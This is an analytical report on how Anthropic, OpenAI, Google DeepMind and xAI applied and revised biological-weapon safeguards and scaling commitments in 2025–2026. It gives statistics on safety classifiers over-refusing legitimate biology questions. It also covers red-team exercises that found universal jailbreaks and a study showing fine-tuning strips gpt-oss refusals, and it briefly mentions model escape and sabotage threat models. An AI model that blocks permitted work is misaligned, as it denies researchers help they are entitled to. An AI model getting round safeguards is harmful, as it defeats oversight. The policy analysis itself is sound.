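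Even so, adding up to a quarter to the cost of running a flagship product is not trivial for a company that spends so much on computing. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems to trace how the overhead then fell, giving each system's overhead as a percentage of the oldest system's. The third column of this table converts those percentages into a rough share of the main model's computing, assuming the oldest system added the 23.7% measured in January 2025.

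| Classifier system | Overhead relative to the oldest system | Rough share of the main model's computing | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 24% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 36% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if suspicious | 27.8% | 7% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
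| Detector inside the main model first, classifier if suspicious | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The conversion is crude because the systems guarded different models, but the last figure agrees with Anthropic's estimate of about 1%. The system that needed the least extra computing was also the hardest to defeat. Anthropic first accepted a 50% increase in computing to get a stronger classifier, then found ways to run it with little extra computing without weakening the protection.

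Refusals fell less than the headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic suggests, because the oldest system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison was refusing only 0.073% by the time they measured it. The big reduction had come earlier. The first prototype, which Sharma and colleagues built for robustness alone, refused about 44% of traffic, which would have made it impossible to sell as a product.

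The classifiers hindered biologists much more than other users. In one test, Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new attacks, and its false alarm rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The classifiers it was preparing for launch blocked 72.3% of a virology test that excluded some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic counted this as evidence of good coverage, but a virologist with ordinary questions would have found the model close to useless without an exemption. The company lost few sales this way because few of its customers are virologists.

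Security took up more staff. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the expected 5–10%. ASL-3 accounts for only part of that staffing, since the company already had a security programme and would want to protect its most valuable asset from rivals anyway. It reported that stricter code reviews, some of them done by Claude, did not significantly slow engineering. It paid outside researchers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 per report, a negligible amount for a company of its size.

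### Whether the launch was delayed

Anthropic mentions no delay in either of its reports on the safeguards, and its preparations make one unlikely. It had published plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before the launch, and some of the security measures were already in place by then. It had also tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 before the launch, with outside researchers attacking them.

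The safeguards may even have brought the launch forward. Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. With ASL-3 in place, the company could sell Opus 4 while it continued to study the question. Otherwise, it would have had to finish the study first or find other measures that gave the same protection.

Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it kept them and applied them more widely. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* shows that Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1, an updated version, needed ASL-4 when it released the model. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the same kind of classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it had exempted the previous Sonnet. Its *Frontier Red Team* still described the original activation as a precaution. If Anthropic had wanted only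 good publicity for one launch, it could have quietly dropped the safeguards. But they were also becoming much cheaper, so keeping them is weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to pay for them.

### The policy revision of 14 May

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote about insiders, people who might use their access to steal the weights. Under the previous version, in force since March, Anthropic had promised to guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now promised protection only against insiders who neither had access to "systems that process model weights" nor could request temporary access.

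Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by defeating the classifiers than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so guarding against those few would hardly change the risk. The same security standard applies to models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic was more worried about those models committing sabotage than about their theft.

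Critics noticed the change within days, and Lovely considered it a more serious retreat than the one over ASL-4, the subject of his article. The critics objected that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because the policy didn't define the systems it referred to. If it covered a large share of the technical staff, criminals could exploit the weakness too, since hackers commonly break into companies by taking over employees' accounts. The critics also doubted Anthropic's reasoning about theft, because one thief could pass the model on to many others. Anthropic had considered that possibility in its safeguards report and judged it unlikely.

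The critics' most damaging complaint was about timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic got to that point before 14 May and its security met only the new standard, it was violating its own policy until it changed the text. It may have complied throughout, for instance by using temporary measures that it didn't want to keep, but nobody outside the company can check.

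The argument resurfaced in November 2025 with Habryka's *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* (2025). Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models in their data centres, while the policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams. He argued that Anthropic probably couldn't stop such a team at one of those companies from stealing the models if that company's executives backed the theft. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every data centre. He and Karnofsky also maintained that the May revision had excluded the threat Habryka described from the standard.

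That reply depended on counting people at other companies as insiders. Habryka had thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff, and guessed that the broader reading raised the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But he had thought the exclusion covered only people with that access, and even after asking colleagues he did not know why the text was broader. He promised to push for a clearer version. Outsiders had little chance of judging whether Anthropic met the standard if one of the policy's main defenders was unsure whom it excluded.

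It is harder to establish whether Anthropic dropped the most expensive part of the standard, because the company never gave a separate cost for each part. It probably dropped one of the most burdensome parts, since well-known controls can keep outsiders out, but guarding against researchers who handle the weights every day slows their work. The requirement for a second person's approval stayed in place, so the revision changed what Anthropic had to prove more than what it had already built.

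One would expect a self-interested developer to weaken a requirement just before it applies. Anthropic defends the change by saying that it wrote the standard in too much detail before it understood the threat, and Karnofsky later conceded that such detail was unlikely to be a good idea. That defence is plausible, and it is fair to argue that a few insiders add little to the risk from novices. But Anthropic could have made the argument about insiders in March, when it published the stricter version, and it acted on that argument only when the stricter version was about to apply.

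### The promise to define ASL-4 first

Lovely argued that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping an older promise. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like, and how to test for it, before it built a model at the current level.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. For biological weapons, the threshold was substantially helping a state weapons programme that already had its own experts. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered specific tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that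 those were still missing. One reader argued that Anthropic might technically not have broken the promise, because it had treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without deciding that it was one.

On 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the launch, Anthropic formally dropped its promise to define the next level's tests, according to its changelog. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so the promise would add needless complexity. Instead, it undertook to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The board must approve such changes, and Anthropic publishes them. Anthropic therefore did not breach the policy in force in May, but it had dropped the earlier promise shortly before it fell due.

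Writing the tests would have cost little. Any large expense would have come from the safeguards that a positive result would trigger, and Anthropic had not specified those either, planning to describe them in a later update. It had decided only that ASL-4 security would have to stop thieves working for a state, which is far harder than anything the safeguards it activated for Opus 4 had to do.

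## Biological safeguards at other developers, 2025

Within eleven weeks of Claude Opus 4's launch, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also applied stronger biological safeguards to models that might not have needed them. OpenAI did so on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and completes long tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same wording for GPT-5 thinking, the slower reasoning model within GPT-5, which came out on 7 August.

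Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, on 1 August. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The evidence was mixed in both cases. ChatGPT agent was better than earlier OpenAI models at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. It did no better than its predecessors on virology questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave it ten questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could speed up a graduate student's work considerably, but that its errors could still set a semi-experienced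 attacker back by months.

OpenAI explained its decision by noting that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone.

Google DeepMind relied mainly on fifteen experts, eight of its own and seven from outside, who worked through what an attacker with few resources would need. They judged that the model was substantially more helpful than web searches at some stages. Other testers found inconsistencies and mistakes that only an expert would notice. The company concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold, but that it needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the full threshold. Its policy allowed it to hold the model back during that study, but it chose to launch with extra safeguards.

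### Monitoring, and what it cost

OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT agent has two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a message is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines how dangerous the content is and whether the user may see it. The second stage uses more compute and runs only on messages the first one flags, as in Anthropic's later classifiers. The system covers all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. OpenAI published the accuracy of both stages but not how much compute they use.

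The accuracy figures give some idea of how much the safeguards hinder biologists. The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and about a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology. These false alarms waste some computing but block nobody. In a deliberately hard test made up of past jailbreaks and borderline cases, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to catch more dangerous exchanges even if it sometimes blocked safe ones. The error rate in everyday use should be much lower than in this test, though plenty of legitimate virology is also borderline.

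OpenAI had also trained the model never to give detailed practical help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which it says can include work on vaccines and medicines. During testing, specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety flagged 25 cases in which the system seemed too cautious about harmless biology. OpenAI planned to let vetted institutions use a less restricted version but was still building that programme at launch. The safeguard therefore made the product much less useful to some researchers, although they were probably too few to matter to OpenAI's revenue.

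Three weeks later, the company tried to reduce this loss in GPT-5 by training the models to judge whether an answer would be safe, instead of whether the user's intentions were good. A model trained this way can give a general answer to a question it would otherwise have refused. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 thinking was both safer and considerably more helpful than o3, which had simply learned to refuse. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the precaution became less burdensome after the developer had committed to it.

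Google DeepMind combined live blocking with limits on how much each person could use the model. An automated system also reviewed conversations afterwards for possible misuse, and people, including weapons specialists, checked what it flagged. The company didn't report how much computing these safeguards used either. The closest it came to measuring lost usefulness was a test of how well the model follows instructions while staying safe, on which Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind counts refusals of harmless requests as failures on this test, but the test covers every subject, so it doesn't show how much help biologists lost.

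Google had little revenue at stake. At launch, only subscribers to a $250-a-month plan could use Deep Think, according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*. Google also did not need to add protection for the model's weights, because its security already met the level its policy required.

Deep Think is the only one of the three models whose developer publicly linked a wait to safety. Google announced it in May, and subscribers waited more than two months for it. Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users* reports that after the announcement, the company gave the model to a small group of trusted testers while running more safety checks and consulting experts. Google also upgraded the model during that time, so the safety work may not have caused much of the wait.

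OpenAI's preparations must have taken time too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with the company through four rounds of attacks and repairs and found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI then blocked. Outsiders can't tell whether this work delayed the launch. If it did, the delay was probably short, and nothing suggests that either company lost much money or fell far behind its rivals.

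### OpenAI's security claim

OpenAI devoted one paragraph of the ChatGPT agent system card to securing the model's weights, which a High rating also requires. It mentioned in general terms access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review from the week after the launch, called this paragraph "vacuous". OpenAI had said that it was activating the safeguards "associated" with High, and the reviewer could not tell whether that included the security standard. The reviewer thought that even a plain statement that OpenAI met the standard would have meant little, because the standard is so loosely worded that such a claim is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The review still rated OpenAI's work on these risks as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's.

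This gap affects any estimate of what the precaution cost. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to need a sizeable share of its staff. OpenAI's decision cost more than its classifiers suggest if it strengthened its security substantially for ChatGPT agent, and very little if it relied on existing security. OpenAI has a reason to keep details from thieves, but Anthropic had described many of its security controls two months earlier, and Google DeepMind at least named the level it met on a published scale from the research organisation RAND.

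### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July, eight days before ChatGPT agent. It published no system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that leading developers usually issue at or near launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

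The safeguards at launch also seem to have been weak. An outside tester reported in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the model refused few dangerous requests on 10 and 11 July and had rudimentary filters for chemical and biological questions by 15 July.

xAI published a fuller account in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60–71% on a virology test on which human experts score 22.1%. It scored 44–47% on spotting errors in biological protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. By then it had filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products, and it instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. It reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests in its main refusal test.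 But those results describe the versions on sale in August, and the company did not say when it had switched the filters on.

xAI later reported more. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, includes the rate at which its filter misses restricted biology requests. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop such weapons. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company was saying that its filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

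Cost is a poor explanation for why xAI launched its model in July without these filters or a card. If the tester's dates are right, xAI added simple filters within six days of the launch, while the model was already on sale. The card it published in August is seven pages long, plus references, and mostly reports standard tests. xAI could have afforded both at launch. Judging by its own scores, it also had at least as much reason for caution as the other companies, so low cost was not enough to get these precautions adopted by then.

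xAI might answer that good classifiers take months to build. That is true of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI used, and matching them could have held up the launch. It is also possible that xAI had some filters from the start and that they worked badly. Neither defence covers the missing test results. The filters that the tester noticed appeared after people had started to complain in public, which fits a reaction to criticism better than a plan, but the timing doesn't prove it.

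### A model that OpenAI could not recall

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, retrain the models and run them on their own computers, with or without a classifier. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models had two cheap safeguards that stay with the weights, but neither was strong. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but its own researchers showed that further training could reduce those refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, cutting several biology datasets by about half. The larger gpt-oss model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general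 ability whose biology data had not been filtered this way. The only strong safeguard was to keep the weights private, so gpt-oss is the one case from 2025 in which OpenAI had no cheap substitute for withholding a model.

Keeping the gpt-oss models private would have cost OpenAI few direct sales, since it was giving them away, but it would have weakened the company's competitive position. An industry figure quoted by Fortune (2025) in April warned that OpenAI would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation" if it ignored developers who use open models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had made a more bluntly commercial argument in a 2022 e-mail to its board, which was disclosed in a lawsuit and reproduced by Willison (2026). He wanted to release a small open model before a competitor did, and thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it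 harder for new ventures to raise money. Fortune reported that at the launch of gpt-oss, Altman spoke of getting AI to as many people as possible. These sources don't put a figure on the benefit, but OpenAI clearly saw value in publishing the models.

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. The model was due in June, but Altman delayed it because of an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). That delay had nothing to do with safety. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the release again, this time for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reports. He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led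 the research, on why this launch was different: "This one can't be deprecated."

The models came out on 5 August, roughly three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned. One would expect a developer weighing the risk in good faith to delay briefly to gather information before an irreversible step. This delay was also inexpensive, since the weights were not going to bring in any revenue.

### The attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

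In its main test, OpenAI did what an attacker might do after downloading the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but not enough to train such a model from scratch.

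On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. It did much worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. The version trained for hacking also did worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after this training.

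Wallace and colleagues called their results noisy. Their training data was fairly small, and a real attacker might find better methods or add back some of the missing biology.

OpenAI also examined how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. SecureBio had found the retrained model generally ahead of DeepSeek R1. Two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out during testing. OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, so it concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It had not retrained the Chinese models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add.

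This reasoning lets other companies' releases set the standard. Each developer can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last without any single release looking like a significant step. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and urged developers to consider a model's absolute risk too.

### Whether the burden of proof changed

OpenAI used some of the same biology tests on ChatGPT agent and the retrained gpt-oss. It treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability but decided that the retrained gpt-oss did not. Yet for every human benchmark OpenAI published on those tests, either both models scored above it or both scored below it.

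| Test | Human benchmark | ChatGPT agent | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% (experts) | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | Below | Below |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below | Below |

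These benchmarks can't explain the different decisions, and OpenAI never published the criteria that could. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR asked OpenAI what score would count as High. It pointed out that o3 had already beaten expert benchmarks on three of four biology tests, so the remaining one, the protocol test, seemed to matter most. OpenAI first replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it would not disclose them or explain the reasoning behind them.

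METR had limited power to insist on this. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication, and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the research. The review still improved the test. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, on the missing criteria.

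OpenAI's decisions would be consistent if its threshold for High lay just above o3. ChatGPT agent beat o3 on tasks that required searching many sources, and SecureBio thought this gave it some new abilities particularly useful to an attacker. The retrained gpt-oss was at or slightly below o3's level. This defence works only if o3 was safely below High. OpenAI itself described its models before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp", and AI Lab Watch doubted that o3 was safely below the threshold, noting that it had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought the model gave novices no meaningful help.

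The burden of proof seems to have shifted between the two releases. OpenAI put safeguards on ChatGPT agent because it could not be confident that the model was below High, and it published gpt-oss because its tests had not shown that the model reached High. It also treated ChatGPT agent's small improvement over earlier models as a reason for caution, since small steps add up, but treated gpt-oss's small improvement over other open models as a reason to go ahead. One would expect OpenAI to apply the stricter standard to gpt-oss, because it cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them.

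In OpenAI's favour, it tested gpt-oss against a more demanding kind of attack, delayed the release to do so, and brought in outside reviewers who criticised its methods. The model may well have added little risk, given what people could already download. The test results also suggested that it was safe to release, so its publication only weakly supports the suspicion that companies never accept an expensive precaution on ambiguous evidence. A slightly more capable gpt-oss would have tested that suspicion much better, but OpenAI has not said what score would have made it keep the weights private.

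## Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It had made the promise in the first version, in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on that version, the company called the promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

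### What would have triggered a pause

The 2023 policy dealt with two kinds of risk. People might misuse a model after its release, so Anthropic set conditions for releasing it. Even an unreleased model could be stolen or escape during internal use, so Anthropic also set conditions for training. If a model was about to become more capable than the company's security could contain, training had to stop. The promise applied whether the added capability came from better algorithms or more computing power.

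Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It could relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' language models already posed the same danger. It said this rule was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

The promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

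The idea of such an exception came from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which also warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. METR's suggested wording was stricter than Anthropic's because it required a developer using the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

By 2025 the most likely cause of a long pause was the security requirement for the higher thresholds. Version 2.2 of the policy called for protection against thieves working for a state once a model could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of its models reaching these abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing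 development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

Under version 2.2, any model that staff could not clear counted as over the threshold, so the company might have had to stop for years on ambiguous evidence. According to the strong form of the suspicion, no developer would do that.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

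| Ability or use | Required by version 2.2 | What Anthropic now plans alone | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet specified | At least ASL-3 safeguards, covering more topics, plus advice to policymakers | The same argument, holding even against well-resourced attackers |
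| Work in sensitive roles where a model could commit sabotage | No separate threshold | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the model will not cause such sabotage |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security and a written safety case | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious staff and misaligned models |

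The first row hardly changes. In the second and fourth rows, Anthropic has moved the demanding security standard from the requirements to the recommendations, where it suggests roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by states. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed a lower AI research threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and the safety case it required. They note that it also removed the radiological and nuclear categories and a pledge to keep assessing cyberattack abilities, and they found no explanation for either of these changes.

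Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February it defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into a single year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

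One close rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the first promise, and one careless rival is enough to release it from the second. Under the old rule, doubt about a model was a reason for caution, whereas doubt about competitors now removes the duty to delay. There will usually be such doubt, because companies keep unreleased models secret. Karnofsky himself thought the new terms had little upside or downside, and described them as mainly a way to signal intentions.

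Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and called the revision mostly a clarification. The addition makes clear that Anthropic had not ruled out pausing unilaterally, but does not oblige it to pause.

A change to the definition of "highly capable" matters more. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated 8 July, a model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplied the effective scale of training by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

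Anthropic would not count the threshold as met on the second test if AI tools were doing much of the research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. It argues that progress might then continue at the same rate, and that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to define that danger, but it also means Anthropic could rely heavily on automated research before either promise to delay applied.

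### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

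Karnofsky expects that a pause by Anthropic alone would do more harm than good in the current political climate. He thinks some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity, that it would probably help them recruit and raise money, and that governments would see Anthropic as alarmist. He also thinks a company has more influence if it proposes a general slowdown while it is in the lead. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and keeps a private document on when one might be right, but he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a promise.

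Ambiguous tests made this problem worse. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, so that it would not hold back alone. But it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. Its laboratory trial on biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the trial finished.

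This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would have persuaded anyone, but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because Anthropic had written the old rule to require caution without proof. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 despite ambiguity. The difference at the higher thresholds was how much Anthropic would have had to give up and, if it is right about its rivals, how little it would have achieved by acting alone.

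Anthropic also argues that the highest security levels may be impossible for one company to reach. It cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly Level 4. Level 5 is still relevant because Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that the top AI research threshold might need more than ASL-4 security. For Level 4, the main support for the argument is Karnofsky's estimate of how long the work would take.

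Anthropic could have escaped the promise less conspicuously by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but came to prefer an open withdrawal to the two alternatives they saw, which were keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its own models added to the danger.

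### Dropped before it fell due

Critics think Anthropic kept only the easy half of a bargain. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects many of their objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he could not recall any of them keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety later, and that they "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with the promise of an ethics board.

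Anthropic's account partly supports this reading. The company says that it met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it kept those safeguards. It withdrew the requirements that it expected to be ruinous or impossible to meet alone. The two groups differ in cost, but they also differ in effectiveness if a lone pause really would leave the world no safer. A company concerned only with its revenue could therefore have made this change, and so could one concerned only with total risk.

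Commitments that don't depend on what rivals do are a better test of motive. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. They expected these promises to be a relatively small burden. Careless competitors can't explain why Anthropic left them out, but fear of another rigid rule might, since Karnofsky thinks badly chosen commitments divert staff from more useful safety work.

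The timing looks bad, though less suspicious than a change just before a launch would. Karnofsky first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared and three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He said that the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day. He also thought that the last moment for a change could come fairly soon, and that waiting until then might do more to encourage a race to the bottom. His account confirms that Anthropic acted before the burdensome requirements applied.

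The timing also counts against Anthropic. In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky, a senior adviser on the policy, began arguing for the change, the company opened version 2.2 by citing its "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. His proposal was not yet a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. But people outside the company were relying on a promise that Karnofsky already wanted to remove.

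People also disagree about how firm that promise was. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said some had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. In an earlier argument, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had answered a sceptic by pointing to the pause commitment in bold type on the policy's second page. After Anthropic changed the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy made its conditions clear, not that the company would never alter them.

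Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic gave too strong an impression, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of promises that people relied on. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said the company's early statements, including some of his own, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He still thought the new policy was better.

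Some critics accept the change in policy but object to the broken promise. Habryka called the old version unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for making the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that a commitment is useful only if people can rely on it in unfavourable conditions. He believed that Anthropic had used its commitment to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make regulation more likely.

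None of this amounts to a refusal to pause. Anthropic has not reported that any model crossed one of the higher thresholds, or that it rejected a proposal to stop training because of particular test results. In February it wrote that the situation it feared, stopping while less careful developers continued, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky did not think that current systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and said his main reason for the change was flaws in the old policy.

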